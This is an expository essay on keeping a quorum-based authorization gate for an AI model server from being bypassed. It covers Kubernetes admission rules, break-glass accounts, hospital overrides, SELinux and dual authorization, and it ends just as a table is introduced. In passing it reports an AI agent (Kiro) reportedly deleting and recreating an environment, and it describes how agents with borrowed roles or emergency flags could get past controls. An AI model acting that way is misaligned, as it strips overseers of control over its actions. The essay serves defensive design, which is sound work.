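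A cluster runs programs from images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs. Each image has a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image, and a publisher can sign the digest. A webhook can fetch that signature and verify it. A built-in policy sees only the request and cannot fetch anything over the network, so it cannot do this, but it can compare the digest in the request with one that the company has approved.

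Kubernetes also has an older controller, ImagePolicyWebhook, that sends image names to an outside service, which approves or rejects the images. It is off by default, and it ignores images that a program attaches only as data. Google runs a comparable check on its own services when it deploys them.

### A rule that only the signed gate may run

Suppose the company with the 3-of-5 gate gives the gate its own namespace and keeps the credential for the model server there. Its rule is that a program may start in this namespace only if the release team has signed every image the program uses. Let d₁ to dᵣ be the digests of those images, t₁ to tᵣ the signatures on them, and pk the release team's public key. With V as before, the rule admits the program only if

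V(pk, d₁, t₁) × V(pk, d₂, t₂) × … × V(pk, dᵣ, tᵣ) = 1.

The company could also require several reviewers to sign each image, so that a new version of the gate needs its own quorum.

This rule works well against an ordinary developer. A developer with the edit role in the namespace could otherwise start a copy of the gate that requires no approvals and run it under the gate's identity. With the rule, the request passes authentication and authorization but fails at admission, because nobody on the release team signed the altered copy. The same request from an AI agent that has borrowed the developer's role would also fail. Admission rules can cover deletions too, so the company could stop an agent from deleting and recreating an environment, which Kiro reportedly did.

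If the key list and the threshold are in a separate settings object, a developer can change them without changing the image, and the admission rule won't block the change. The company should close this gap by building both into the signed image or by writing another rule for the settings.

The second gap is that no admission rule stops a holder of the edit role from reading the gate's credential, so the company should withhold that role in the gate's namespace. The company can also avoid storing a long-lived credential by issuing the gate a certificate when it starts and renewing it regularly. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) lists support for such certificates among the features that are now stable.

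### Failing open and failing closed

When a signature check relies on a webhook that doesn't answer, the API server by default waits ten seconds and then applies the rule's failure policy, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The default policy is to reject the request, which is called failing closed. The alternative, failing open, is to let the request through. Kubernetes (2023) says that failing closed makes the cluster less available, but failing open defeats the purpose of the rule.

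A checker that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the rule fails closed, nobody can start a new copy of the gate during those hours, but running copies continue. If it fails open, anyone with ordinary permission to start programs in the namespace can start an unsigned program.

The average also understates the danger of failing open, because the outage may not be an accident. Anyone who can stop the checker or cut its network connection can choose when the nine hours happen. Far more people usually have permission to restart a service than to edit security rules, and a fail-open rule lets any of them who can also start programs bypass the gate. Failing closed is the better choice for a gate around high-consequence commands, because restricted commands should be rare and most of them can wait.

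A checker that fails closed can block its own restart. If it runs inside the cluster and the rule covers it too, its replacement after a crash needs approval from a program that is no longer running. Two webhooks that check each other can get stuck in the same way. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises operators to exempt the namespace where the webhook runs. Anyone who can change programs in that namespace can then replace the checker, so the guide also tells operators to limit access to the namespace.

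Built-in policies avoid most of this because they run in the API server, which accepts no requests when it is down. They still need a failure policy for errors in the rule itself, and that policy also defaults to refusing the request. A company that copied the documentation's sample configuration for ImagePolicyWebhook unchanged would have a check that fails open, allowing images when the outside service fails.

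### Why a cluster-admin could remove the rule

Policies and webhook settings have traditionally been objects in the cluster, which administrators create, edit and delete through the same interface as other objects. A cluster-admin blocked from starting an unsigned gate could therefore delete the rule and then start it. The administrator could also change the binding so that violations only produce a warning, which would be harder to notice because the policy would still appear in the list.

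Kubernetes did not allow the obvious remedy, a rule against changing the rules. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* states that a policy of this type cannot prevent changes to the bindings of such policies, and webhooks had a similar restriction. The developers added these exemptions because a faulty rule could otherwise reject every change, including its own removal, and nobody could then repair the cluster through the interface. The same exemptions let an administrator undo a rule that was working as intended.

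Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design document for the feature that changed this, considers several other remedies:

- The developers could have added prohibitions to the permission system, which until then could only grant rights. They judged that this would require a major redesign for the sake of one use.
- An operator could compile a custom check into the API server. Few operators want to maintain their own version of the server.
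- An outside tool could watch the rules and put back any that disappear. The rule would still be missing for a while, and a person who wanted to start one program would not need long.

The third option is still worth having as an alarm, particularly if the tool reports to someone other than the cluster's administrators.

Policies could also fail to apply when nobody had deleted them. A new cluster, or one that staff were restoring from a backup, began accepting requests before anyone had loaded its policies. Rules stored in the datastore also depended on the datastore working.

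### Rules that the API server reads from disk

In the spring of 2026, Kubernetes version 1.36 introduced manifest-based admission control. An operator writes the rules in files called manifests and puts the files in a directory on the machine that runs the API server. The server loads these rules before it accepts any requests and applies them ahead of the rules in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, users cannot see or change these rules through the API.

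Rules on disk, unlike rules in the cluster, can also protect other rules. The developers' example rejects any request to change or delete a policy or webhook setting that carries a "protected" label. They could lift the old restriction because operators no longer repair faulty rules through the interface. Instead, the operator edits the file on disk, and the server detects the change and loads the new version.

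A single invalid file at startup prevents the server from starting. If the server finds an invalid file later, it logs the error and keeps enforcing the last valid version. Both are forms of failing closed, so a typing error can't silently switch off the protection.

Rules on disk can't refer to anything stored in the cluster, so they can call the signature-checking webhook only at a fixed address, not by its service name inside the cluster. This is inconvenient, but it encourages the company to run the checker somewhere else, where cluster-admins have no rights over it. If the checker stays in the cluster, a cluster-admin may be unable to delete the rule but can still replace the checker.

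A simpler design omits the webhook. The company writes the digest of the approved gate image into a rule on disk, and the API server compares the requested image's digest with it whenever someone tries to start a program in the gate's namespace. This leaves no separate checker that could fail or be taken over. Somebody has to edit the file on every API server for each new release of the gate, but that seems worthwhile for a program of a few hundred lines that seldom changes.

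Companies that copy the published examples may leave some rules unguarded. In the developers' announcement, the rule that guards other rules covers four types of object. The version in the reference documentation covers six, adding policies that alter requests and the bindings for those policies. Neither version covers the objects in which Gatekeeper and Kyverno store their own rules, so a company that uses those tools has to add them. Each server also reads its own files, and nothing keeps the servers consistent, but each server publishes a digest of its current rules that monitoring staff can compare with the others.

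The feature was first proposed in April 2020, for webhooks only. It moved from alpha to beta in Kubernetes 1.37, which was released on 26 August 2026 and is still the current version as of early December. The Kubernetes list of optional features shows it as on by default from that version, but it does nothing until an operator supplies files, so most clusters that upgrade will see no difference. Version 1.38 is due on 16 December, according to the Kubernetes release calendar. Practical experience with the feature is still limited, and the developers want feedback from at least two production users and two releases of stable use in production before they call it stable.

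### Who can still remove a rule on disk

The developers' announcement on the Kubernetes blog claims that baseline policies now "can't be removed by a cluster admin, accidentally or otherwise". The design document states a narrower claim, that nobody can bypass or modify the rules through the Kubernetes API. The narrower claim holds, so a cluster-admin with only API access cannot delete the rule that protects the gate.

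Someone with permission to change the API server's settings and restart it can still turn the feature off, as the design document explains. Anyone who can write to the directory can also change the rules while the server is running. The document calls these people platform or cluster operators and distinguishes them from cluster administrators, whom they may want to restrain. In a large company, the two groups may well be separate teams. In a small one, the same few engineers probably hold both sets of rights, so moving the rule to disk protects the gate from their mistakes but doesn't stop them from disabling it deliberately.

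Administrators with different job titles may still have overlapping rights. In some clusters, the control plane's machines are part of the cluster, and a cluster-admin may be able to reach their disks. The defence is to run the control plane on separate machines with separate accounts. The Kubernetes project's security documentation says that direct control of a cluster's machines or its datastore lies outside admission control.

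Anyone who can change the source of the files can also change the rule. The developers suggest delivering the files with configuration management tools such as Ansible or Puppet, which copy settings to many machines at once. They also mention ConfigMaps, which are settings objects stored in a cluster. If a file comes from a ConfigMap, that cluster's administrators control the rule again. A company should therefore require a second person's approval for changes to the source of the files, and limit who may log in to the servers that receive them.

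Somebody has to be able to repair faulty admission rules, and that person can also remove sound ones. Kubernetes used to give this power to everyone with the cluster-admin role, but an operator can now reserve it for the people who control the API server's disk. This is an improvement because there are usually fewer of them and they log in less often. It also gives a company a sensible way to limit an AI agent that maintains a cluster. The company can grant the agent broad rights through the API and let only people control the disk, provided the agent has no route to the control plane's machines.

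### When a cloud provider holds the disk

Many companies rent a managed control plane from a cloud provider, whose engineers run the API server and the datastore while the customer administers the cluster through the interface. No one at the company, including its cluster-admins, then has an account on the machine that holds the rule files. This separates the people who administer the cluster from the people who control the gate's rule files, which a small company struggles to do with its own staff.

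The customer also depends on the provider for a way to put its rule on that disk. If the provider offers none, the customer must keep the rule as an ordinary object in the cluster, where a cluster-admin can delete it. If the provider offers a setting in the customer's cloud account, the power to remove the rule belongs to whoever can change that setting. The best arrangement for a gate would be for the provider to change the rule only after a quorum of the customer's approvers agrees, much as AWS already handles changes to its approval teams.

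The table shows who can remove the rule under each arrangement.

| Rights held | Rule stored in the cluster | Rule on the company's own control plane | Rule on a provider's control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit role in the gate's namespace | No | No | No |
| cluster-admin | Yes | Only if the role also reaches the control plane's machines or the source of the files | Only if the provider lets cluster-admins change the files |
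| Root on the control plane's machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the provider's staff have it |
| Cloud account owner | Yes | Yes, if the account rents those machines | Only through settings that the provider offers |

A managed control plane adds the provider's engineers to the trusted computing base. They are less likely than the company's own staff to have a motive for overriding this gate, and they may not know it exists. But the company cannot vet them or see what they do on the machine, so it has to rely on the provider's internal controls.

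A rule stored on the provider's disk also protects only one cluster. The cloud account's owner can usually create a second cluster without the rule and run an altered gate there. That gate can't connect to the model if the model server accepts only a credential that exists in the first cluster, and nobody can read or reissue that credential. If the account's owner also administers the model server, the rule offers no protection.

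## What do emergency accounts do to the gate?

The Kubernetes developers left operators a way to repair a faulty admission rule because somebody will eventually need it. Companies do the same for whole systems with a break-glass account, an emergency account or override that skips normal approval. It is named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm.

A gate with an override has two entrances. Let Q be 1 if three valid signatures are present and E be 1 if someone has properly invoked the override, and let each be 0 otherwise. The gate forwards the command if

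max(Q, E) = 1.

If one person can invoke the override, one person can run any restricted command, however large the quorum is.

### How organisations lock themselves out

Microsoft lists several ways a customer of Entra, its staff sign-in service, can lose all administrative access. The customer may use another provider for sign-in, and that provider may be down. A mobile network failure may stop administrators from getting the calls or texts that confirm their identity. The last person to hold the top role, Global Administrator, may have left the organisation.

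A customer's own rules can also lock it out when nothing has broken. Entra allows administrators' roles to stay inactive until someone approves their activation. If the customer has named no approvers, administrators whose roles are already active must approve the requests. If no administrator has an active role, nobody can approve an activation.

The 3-of-5 gate can fail in the same way, because changes to its key list also need a quorum. If an office fire destroys three of the five approvers' devices and there are no backups, the two remaining approvers can't authorize replacement keys. Someone with root would have to edit the list by hand, which the quorum rule was supposed to prevent. Root access therefore serves as an override even if none was planned, but nobody has decided who may use it that way or set up an alarm for it.

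Operators more often argue that an interruption would do too much harm. Tiffiany (2026), in *Don't Get Locked Out*, tells non-profit organisations that regaining control quickly can decide whether they keep delivering essential services. The argument is weaker for this gate, because most requests never pass through it and customers would probably not notice if it failed overnight. It would be much stronger if the company also put the commands for repairing its service behind the gate.

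### Microsoft's advice on emergency accounts

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in its cloud, so that a failure in the customer's own systems does not disable them. These accounts hold the Global Administrator role permanently, with no activation step. Administrators sign in to them with a passkey or a certificate, and the method should differ from the one they normally use. The customer keeps the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorized people can reach them.

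Microsoft also advises the customer to exempt these accounts from any Conditional Access policy that could block them, because a policy might lock an account out during the emergency it exists for. These policies set conditions for signing in, such as using an approved device. The exemption makes sense, but it leaves some of the organisation's most powerful accounts with fewer checks than an ordinary employee's.

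Monitoring is supposed to make up for this. Every sign-in should alert other administrators, and a review should then establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Microsoft wants customers to test the accounts at least every 90 days and to change the safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* adds that an organisation that skips the tests may find out in a crisis that the credentials have expired or the alerts don't work.

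By default, emergency accounts belong to no particular person, so the sign-in log does not identify who opened the safe. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which make people more accountable. Individual accounts seem the better choice for a company with an authorization gate. If the company uses shared accounts, the safe should at least have its own record of who opened it.

Emergency accounts can defeat a gate even if it has no override of its own. Someone who takes a credential from a safe can use the identity system to sign in as the engineer who has root on the gate's machine, and then change the gate. Everyone who can open either safe is therefore an administrator of the gate. To prevent this, the company can give the gate's machine a sign-in that the identity system does not control.

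*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) disputes the idea that emergency accounts need permanent rights. It proposes accounts that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve. In support, it cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with permanent high privileges. Ordinary accounts can have such privileges too, so the breach is weak evidence against emergency accounts in particular. The proposal would stop someone acting alone with a stolen credential, but it brings back the lockout that Microsoft warns about, in which nobody is available to approve. The proposal is safe only if the emergency approvers and the system they use don't depend on whatever has failed.

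Administrators also disagree about how many emergency routes to keep. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* describes an informal online poll about whether to give an application, as well as people, an emergency identity with the Global Administrator role. The 817 votes produced no clear consensus. One drawback for a gate is that a program or an AI agent can use an application's credential without anyone retrieving it from a safe.

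### Google's emergency flag

Google builds an emergency override into its deployment check, Binary Authorization for Borg. The check normally lets sensitive services run only code that has been through the company's review and build process. In an emergency, a developer can set a flag to deploy unreviewed code. Google explains in its account, last updated in May 2024, that restoring the service comes first during an outage. Developers can also use the flag when the check itself fails and would otherwise block a deployment.

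A developer who uses the emergency procedure has to submit a written justification. The system logs it with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service's identity. At least once a day, a separate process looks for jobs that break the current policy, including emergency deployments, and alerts the owners.

These measures make abuse hard to hide, provided the developer cannot rewrite the log, but they don't prevent the unreviewed code from running. The snapshot is more useful than the justification because it preserves what the developer deployed, whatever reason they gave.

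Detection may still come too late when the gate guards a model's weights. One terabyte of weights takes less than 14 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so a security officer who opened the alert after 15 minutes would be too late to stop the theft. The prospect of being caught also does little to deter an intruder with a stolen account, or someone like Muneeb Akhter who has just lost his job. A company that copies Google's design should decide whether AI agents may set the flag, since an agent with a developer's rights could write a convincing justification in seconds.

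### How hospital overrides became routine

Hospitals have long used overrides because a doctor may urgently need a patient's records when no access rule connects the two. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, gives the usual justification that, in a crisis, having the information matters more than privacy. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) reproduces a typical override screen. It warns users that they are about to override patient security and that the system will log what they do next as an exception, then asks for a name, a password and a reason.

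*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg did not think the term still applied. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, partly because the log was huge and partly because many of the recorded reasons for access were predefined or uninformative.

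Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, write that hospitals must check self-authorization (also called break-glass access) for abuse. But these accesses produce so much varied data that people struggle to tell by hand which were legitimate.

Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen) found similar problems at four large hospital trusts in the spring of 2014. According to its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, the trusts had two kinds of exceptional access. Staff could open the record of a patient outside their current care by giving a reason, or they could use a broader emergency right that also crossed the boundary between physical and mental health care. In both cases, the software accepted any word or even a single character as the reason.

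Only two of the four trusts used the emergency right, but the other two were not necessarily strict. In one of the record systems in Oslo, the lesser exception already gave almost as much access as an emergency right would have. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee could open a record to other staff for 24 hours by stating a reason.

Log checks were rare. The Oslo trust reported more than 100 million record lookups a year. The North Norway trust had done 45 checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it did about ten a year. Bergen reported reviewing its emergency log every month, but Riksrevisjonen concluded that none of the trusts systematically looked for improper access on its own initiative.

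More reviewers would not have solved the problem. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million accesses in one week. At ten seconds each, checking them all would keep about 280 people busy full time. The paper suggests having software look for an ordinary explanation for each access, so people need to examine only the accesses it can't explain.

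Some evidence is more favourable to overrides. In *From Legislation to Practice*, user logs from a hospital in Porto indicated that a break-glass step kept more unauthorized people out of genetic reports. A warning can deter someone who is merely curious, even if staff with a legitimate need routinely click through it. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a nonrandomized trial, an email after the first offence was 95 percent effective in preventing another. Preventing repeat offences is useful to a hospital, but it does less to protect a model's weights, which someone needs to steal only once.

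Restricted commands should be far rarer than record lookups, so a company could investigate every use of its override. The hospital research is more relevant to why staff use overrides. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, describes nurses overriding the pharmacist's check for non-urgent needs, and mentions queues and confusion about the rules among the causes. If the gate's approvers take two days to answer, its users will probably start using the override for non-urgent work too. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their log suggested how to meet staff's needs without exceptions, and a company could study its own overrides to do the same.

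### A flood and a false flood

Suppose a river is rising towards the company's data centre. Staff have four hours to copy the model's weights to another site, but the command to export weights is restricted. A storm has cut the mobile network, so they can reach only two of the five approvers.

Now suppose an administrator who lacks root on the model server waits until three approvers are on a long flight, then falsely reports a flood. The administrator asks to copy the weights to another server, which the administrator secretly controls.

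The table compares five designs for the override. The times are rough assumptions.

| Override | People needed | Time | Real flood | False flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sealed credential | 1 | Minutes | Weights saved | Weights stolen |
| Credential split between two holders | 2 | About an hour | Weights saved if both holders are available | Theft fails unless the second holder helps or believes the story |
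| Delay with notice | 1, if nobody objects | 12 hours | Too late | Theft fails if an approver sees the notice and objects |
| Different quorum: 3 of 9 | 3 | An hour or more | Weights saved if staff reach one of the four reserves | Theft fails unless three people help or believe the story |
| Stop-only | 1 | Minutes | Service shut down; weights lost unless a copy exists elsewhere | Service interrupted, but nothing stolen |

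A sealed physical credential works better against remote intruders and AI agents than the table suggests, because they cannot open a safe. It restrains staff in the building much less.

Splitting the credential helps only if the second holder checks the first holder's story independently, for example by calling the data centre on a known number. Bybit's signers relied on a screen that someone else had altered, and a second holder who relies on the first one's description of a flood is in much the same position. Splitting also limits only who can start the emergency session, not what they do in it. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) addresses this problem in health records with an emergency override that produces a signed token. The token specifies what the user may see and for how long, and the system that controls the records enforces those limits. The company could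 use a token that permits one export, only to its own backup site, so that an administrator who falsely claimed a flood would gain nothing by invoking the override.

A delay is useless against a flood but works well for the office fire. The two surviving approvers could propose replacement keys, and the change could take effect after a week unless one of the five objected. The person making the request must not be able to block the notice or change the clock that times the week.

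Whether a different quorum would help depends on how many people answer at short notice. If each of n approvers answers with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least k of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Suppose p is 0.6 in the middle of the night. Then the chance of reaching 3 of 5 is about 68 percent. Lowering the threshold to 2 of 5 raises it to 91 percent, but a thief then needs only one accomplice. Adding four reserves and keeping the threshold at three raises it to 97.5 percent, which is better on both counts.

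The reserves increase the number of three-person groups that an attacker could corrupt or deceive from 10 to 84. The calculation assumes that approvers are unavailable for unrelated reasons, but a storm can make several unavailable at once, so some of the reserves should live in another region. When the gate's software has failed, the extra approvers help only if a separate system can count their signatures.

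### Which commands need an override at all?

Critics of overrides think abuse is most likely during a claimed emergency. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* points out that everyone trained to respond to emergencies can open confidential records, even with no medical reason to do so. Administrators have an advantage over hospital staff because they can cause the emergency themselves by stopping the gate. An emergency also makes haste, missing approvers and an unusual destination for the data look less suspicious.

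Operators can fairly reply that honest organisations get locked out too, and that engineers who cannot get into a failing system will improvise. But this justifies an override only for commands that an emergency requires, and the company can reduce the number of these commands in advance. For example, if it keeps an encrypted copy of the weights at a second site, with the decryption key under separate control, a flood at the first site is no longer a reason to export them.

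For the commands that remain, it matters whether the company can undo them. Povey, whom Preuveneers and Joosen credit as one of the first to argue for break-glass access, proposed letting users exceed their rights in transactions that the system could later roll back. After a mistaken override, the company can restore a setting or switch a model's safeguards back on, though it can't recall the answers the model gave while they were off. It can't undo the theft of a model's weights, so export is a poor candidate for any override that one person can invoke.

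Stopping the model is the best candidate for an emergency power that one engineer can use alone. A false alarm would interrupt the company's service for some hours, but stopping the model in a real emergency may prevent serious harm. The control should cut the model server's power or network connection directly, so that it works even when the gate does not. Giving one engineer this power is less attractive if people depend on the model for something urgent, such as dispatching ambulances. A malicious employee could then do real damage by stopping the model, so the company would need another way to do that work before it gave anyone the switch.

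Restarting the service after an emergency stop should require the usual quorum of approvers. Otherwise an administrator could stop the service, alter the gate while it was down, and restart everything as if the emergency had passed. Before signing, the approvers should have someone other than that administrator compare the gate's code and key list with the approved versions. Someone with root on the model server could still restart the model without the approvers' signatures.

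## Can root's powers be divided so that no one person can alter the gate?

All the defences described so far leave somebody, usually a person with root, who can override the gate alone. A company needs administrators, but it can try to divide their rights so that none of them can change the gate without a second person.

### The two-key principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles that engineers still use to design secure systems, including separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

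Dual authorization applies the same principle to a single command by requiring two authorized people to approve it. The 3-of-5 gate is a stronger version for the commands that staff send to the model. But the company has no such rule for the commands that administrators send to the gate's own machine, so one person with root access can run them alone.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) described a method businesses use to prevent fraud, which they called separation of duty. One employee authorizes an order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, so that no single employee can pay for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson added that a person who certifies a procedure as correct should not be allowed to run it.

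For the gate, this means that no engineer should be able to both approve and install a new version. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that employees can defeat the method by colluding. They suggested assigning people to some tasks at random, so that conspirators could work together only by chance.

### Restricting root on one machine

Root bypasses the Linux kernel's ordinary permission checks, but the kernel can also enforce checks that apply to root. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the NSA released in 2000, attaches a label to every program and file. A program may use a file only if a written policy allows that combination of labels. The company could write a policy under which only the gate can read the credential for the model server, and only the release tool can replace the key list. An intruder who took over another service running as root on the same machine could then neither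 read the credential nor replace the list.

Russell Coker, who worked on SELinux for the Debian version of Linux, demonstrated this by publishing a machine's root password on the internet. Anyone could log in as root and see how little the account could do.

Ordinary installations restrain administrators much less. Under the standard policy on Red Hat's systems, SELinux confines many services, but an administrator who logs in as root is almost unrestricted. A stricter policy can divide root's work into three roles, for running the system, maintaining the SELinux policy and managing the audit logs. This comes close to splitting root's powers, but somebody has to write and maintain rules for everything the machine does.

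The holder of the policy role can still load a policy that allows everything. SELinux has a setting that blocks policy changes until the next restart, but whoever controls the machine's startup settings can restart it with SELinux off.

Linux also has a lockdown mode, which became part of the standard kernel in 2019. It stops root from altering the running kernel, for example by loading code without a valid signature. A stricter setting also stops root from reading secrets out of the kernel's memory. Lockdown helps protect SELinux, because root could otherwise change the kernel that enforces its policy. On its own, lockdown does little to protect the gate, because the gate is an ordinary program whose files root can still replace.

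Nobody can relax lockdown while the machine is running, but it also depends on how the machine starts. Several versions of Linux turn lockdown on when Secure Boot, a firmware feature that starts only software with a recognised signature, is enabled. Someone who can turn off Secure Boot or add their own signing key can start a kernel without lockdown.

Apple's System Integrity Protection, introduced in 2015, stops root on a Mac from changing the operating system's files or interfering with Apple's system programs. Turning it off requires restarting the Mac in recovery mode, normally with someone at the keyboard, and Apple can change the protected files through signed updates. It protects Apple's software but not a gate that another company wrote. It is more useful on the approvers' laptops, where it makes the operating system harder to corrupt, but it doesn't cover the application that displays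 each command, which is the kind of software used to deceive Bybit's signers.

With these mechanisms in place, the person who controls how a machine starts matters more than the person with root. This helps the company because a restart interrupts the service and is harder to hide than an edited file. The company can require two people to change the startup settings and have someone outside the operations team investigate every unplanned restart. If the machine is rented, the owner of the cloud account may be able to restart it or replace its disk, so using that account should also require two people.

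### Dual authorization in the US government's catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually known as SP 800-53. Federal agencies choose controls from it for their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. Four of its entries bear directly on the gate:

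- **AC-3(2)** requires two people to approve whichever privileged commands the organisation specifies.
- **CM-5(4)** requires two people to approve changes to specified parts of a system. NIST expects both to have the skill to judge whether the change is correct.
- **AU-9(5)** requires two people to approve moving or deleting specified audit records.
- **AC-5** covers separation of duties. NIST's examples include keeping the staff who administer access rights from also administering the audit function.

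Together these measures would cover the gate's program, its key list and its log. An administrator would need a second person to alter the gate and another approval to erase the record of the change.

NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The moderate and high baselines include separation of duties, but none of the baselines includes the three dual-authorization controls. An agency that follows the high baseline has to review and approve changes, but it doesn't need a mechanism that stops an administrator from making a change alone. A company that wants dual authorization for its gate therefore has to add it to the baseline, and a supplier's statement that it meets the high baseline isn't evidence that the supplier has added it.

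NIST recommends rotating the people who give the second approval to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response.

### Google's deployment check, step by step

Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, the deployment check with the emergency flag, is a detailed public example of divided privileges at a large company. Borg is Google's in-house counterpart to Kubernetes. Google says the check is meant to limit what one employee can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given too much access by mistake. Amazon said the last of these happened with Kiro.

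A change to a sensitive service normally goes through five steps:

1. **Review.** At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, and the owners of the affected system must agree to it.
2. **Build.** An isolated build system, separate from the employees who use it, turns the source code into a program. It also signs a certificate of provenance, which records the sources, the other components, the build settings and a digest of the result.
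3. **Request.** Someone responsible for running the service asks Borg to start the program under the service's identity. Other employees can't do this.
4. **Check.** Borg's central controller compares the request with the service's policy. It gives the program the cryptographic certificate that proves its identity only if the request complies.
5. **Recheck.** The search for emergency deployments, which runs at least daily, also finds programs that no longer comply because their policies have changed.

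The fourth step is particularly useful for a gate because other services grant a program permissions based on its identity. Suppose the model server accepts commands only from a program with the gate's certificate. An engineer might run an altered gate somewhere, but without the certificate it couldn't send commands to the model.

Settings go through the same review as code by default, so changes to the key list would still be reviewed if it were stored separately from the program. Changes to each service's policy also need review, so an engineer can't quietly loosen the policy before deploying something it would have blocked.

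Google says that services without access to sensitive data may follow a looser policy or none. In rare cases, other services can get an approved exception or opt out of the check at deployment, which leaves only the later monitoring. Google doesn't always have the same review controls for outside developers' changes to the open-source code it imports. Provenance records which sources and components went into a program, but it doesn't prove that the build tools hadn't been tampered with, so Thompson's altered compiler would still be a problem.

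The most important exception here is for machine learning. Google writes that iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis are poorly suited to human review before deployment. It uses other controls to compensate, but does not describe them. The exception is understandable, since a researcher may change an experiment many times a day and would get little done if a colleague had to review each change. A gate changes slowly and can go through full review. But if experimental jobs can read the same weights that the gate protects, a researcher could copy them without involving the gate or a second person. Where it can, the company should give such jobs smaller models or separate copies of less valuable ones, and it should limit what leaves the machines they run on.

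Somebody also has to maintain the check itself. Google says the systems that enforce it are subject to strict automated requirements and additional manual controls, but gives no details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many Google employees would have to cooperate to change the check.

### Removing the administrator's login

A deployment check does not stop an engineer with root access from altering the program once it is running. Google aims to address this with Zero Touch Production, in which people have no direct access to the systems that serve its users and instead make predictable, controlled changes through automated tools.

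*Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, explains why the tools should offer only a few narrow actions. An administrator with an ordinary login can do almost anything the account allows, and a log entry that someone opened a session shows very little about what they did in it. Recording the session is not enough, because a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many recording methods.

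Narrow actions also make a second person's approval more meaningful. The company could offer its administrators three actions on the gate: install the release with a given digest, restart the gate, and copy the log. The second person would then know exactly what they were approving. If they approved a root login instead, they would be trusting their colleague with everything the colleague did before logging out.

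Barrett and colleagues also suggest having someone sign a settings file independently of the automated tool that distributes it. If the receiving machine checks the signature, an intruder who takes over the tool can stop a distribution but can't send out a malicious file. This resembles Clark and Wilson's rule that approving and carrying out a procedure should be separate jobs.

Zero Touch Production needs extensive automation, and no set of tools covers every fault. For unforeseen repairs, Barrett and colleagues suggest sending administrators through a closely monitored intermediate machine, which can require a colleague to approve each command. Fewer people then have direct access, but some still do, because the intermediate machine and the machines that run the tools have administrators of their own.

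### Two-party review outside Google

Google contributed the main ideas of its deployment check to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification that any software producer can follow. SLSA grades how well a producer protects its source code and build process. The highest level for source code, level 4, requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected version of the code. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is not trusted.

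The history of SLSA suggests that two-person review is a demanding requirement. An early draft included it in the top level, the first stable version in 2023 left out all source-code requirements, and a later version restored them as a separate track. Many open-source projects have only one active maintainer and would have to recruit another to meet the two-person requirement.

SLSA is useful to the company because it gives outsiders a standard way to check how a release was made. The model server's operators could refuse any release of the gate that lacked evidence of two-party review. But the specification covers how software reaches the machine, and someone with root access can still change the software after it arrives.

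### How much protection does a second person add?

Suppose 20 administrators have rights over the gate, and each is corrupt with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The figure is invented, because studies of insider sabotage do not supply a real one. If one person can alter the gate, the company is exposed when at least one of the 20 is corrupt:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2 percent.

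If altering it takes two people, at least two must be corrupt:

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7 percent.

Requiring a second person cuts the risk to less than a tenth. The benefit could be greater, because corrupt administrators may not know about each other and proposing a crime to an honest colleague is dangerous. If the system chose the second person at random from the other 19, an administrator with one accomplice would get that accomplice only about 5 percent of the time.

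The calculation also assumes that an honest second person always catches a malicious change. The chance that exactly one of the 20 administrators is corrupt is 16.5 percent. If reviewers miss one well-disguised change in ten, a lone corrupt administrator adds 1.7 percentage points to the risk, as much as collusion does. Training reviewers and keeping changes small may therefore reduce the risk as much as vetting staff.

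Independence is the weakest assumption. Write c for the probability that a single cause, such as a manager's order or one intruder, brings all the administrators under the same control. For a rule that needs k people, the risk becomes

c + (1 − c) × P(at least k).

The table shows the effect of a c of 2 percent.

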